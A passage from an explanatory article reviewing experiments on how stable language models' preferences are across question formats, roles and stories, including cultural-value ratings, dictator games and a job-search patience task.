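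They conclude that GPT-4o's answers are largely constructed in response to the format of the question, much as Slovic argued for people. But the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o contradicted itself, because the shorter list had no neutral answer. An indifferent person choosing from that list would also have to favour one side. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have a preference but have learned in training to answer such questions neutrally.

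Some of the other changes Khan and colleagues tested may be good reasons for a model to answer differently. In one experiment, models rated job applicants' cover letters while playing the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role significantly affected the ratings for three of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. A manager and a coach could reasonably look for different things in a letter, but Khan and colleagues count the differences as instability because they think these roles shouldn't change how a model views it.

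They also found that grouping countries by only one or two cultural dimensions does little to predict how the countries would be grouped by all six. This was true of both the models' answers and real survey data from 65 countries, so the failure to generalise from a few values to many is not unique to models.

Cook and colleagues' evidence has problems too. They acknowledge that Fehr and Schmidt's formula is flexible enough to explain almost any behaviour in their dictator game, so a good fit is weak evidence. They also tested only one set of basic instructions for each role, so offers that don't depend on the size of the pot might still change a lot if the instructions were paraphrased.

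Their job search problem is a more demanding test. The model plays an unemployed worker who gets a daily benefit and must accept or reject a permanent job at a given wage. From the lowest wage it accepts, the researchers calculated its patience, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives tomorrow (0.5 means 50 cents).

A person's patience shouldn't depend on the wages and benefits on offer. But when Cook and colleagues varied these and other details, the patience estimates for the same model and story usually had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. Mistral Small 3.1's estimated patience also depended on the story, and was about 0.46 higher when the problem was about finding a job than when it was about selling a financial asset. The researchers describe the models' preferences in this task as more fragile.

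The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Khan and colleagues mostly tested changes that should not matter and found that they did. Cook and colleagues changed the role and the story, which can matter, and found that the effects were often predictable. A model can be unreliable when irrelevant details change and still respond predictably to a new role or story. Khan and colleagues also accept that some preferences may be stable in specific circumstances, and they recommend that researchers publish their plans before running an experiment.

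### How models do on the tests

Models vary a lot on the rewording test. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku passed it with Einwiller and colleagues' ten wordings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Kimi K1.5 reacted strongly to trivial changes.

Individual differences between language models are surprisingly stable. If we rank the ten models in Polachek and colleagues' study by how much they gave at each stake, the rankings for 20 and 200,000 rupees correlate at about 0.98, and those for 20 and 2,000 rupees at about 0.72. Cook and colleagues' ten models also kept roughly the same order when their role changed, with correlations of about 0.66 to 0.85 between the three roles. One exception was Mistral Small 3.2, which made the second-highest offer as Player A but only the seventh-highest when it divided the pot with the user.

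These correlations are much higher than those in the Vietnamese village, but the comparison is unfair to people because each model's figure is based on many answers, which removes most of the noise, while each household made only one decision per occasion. Some of the lasting differences between models may also come from how well they understood the game.

There is much less evidence on whether models respond to relevant facts. Many models respond to a change of role or story, but usually the prompt also changed in other ways. Without an experiment on earned money, we can't say whether the models that always split windfalls evenly would split the money differently when someone has a better claim to it. If they gave half regardless of who did the work, they would be very stable but would fail this test.

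Predictions for models have also had mixed success. The preferences estimated in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* often carried over from one game to another, at least for models playing a persona. The rules in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* often carried over poorly from some wordings to others.

Cook and colleagues' invented characters are another example of a dictator-game pattern that didn't hold in a different task. The choice of character explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers in the dictator game, but only about 1% of the variation in the job search problem.
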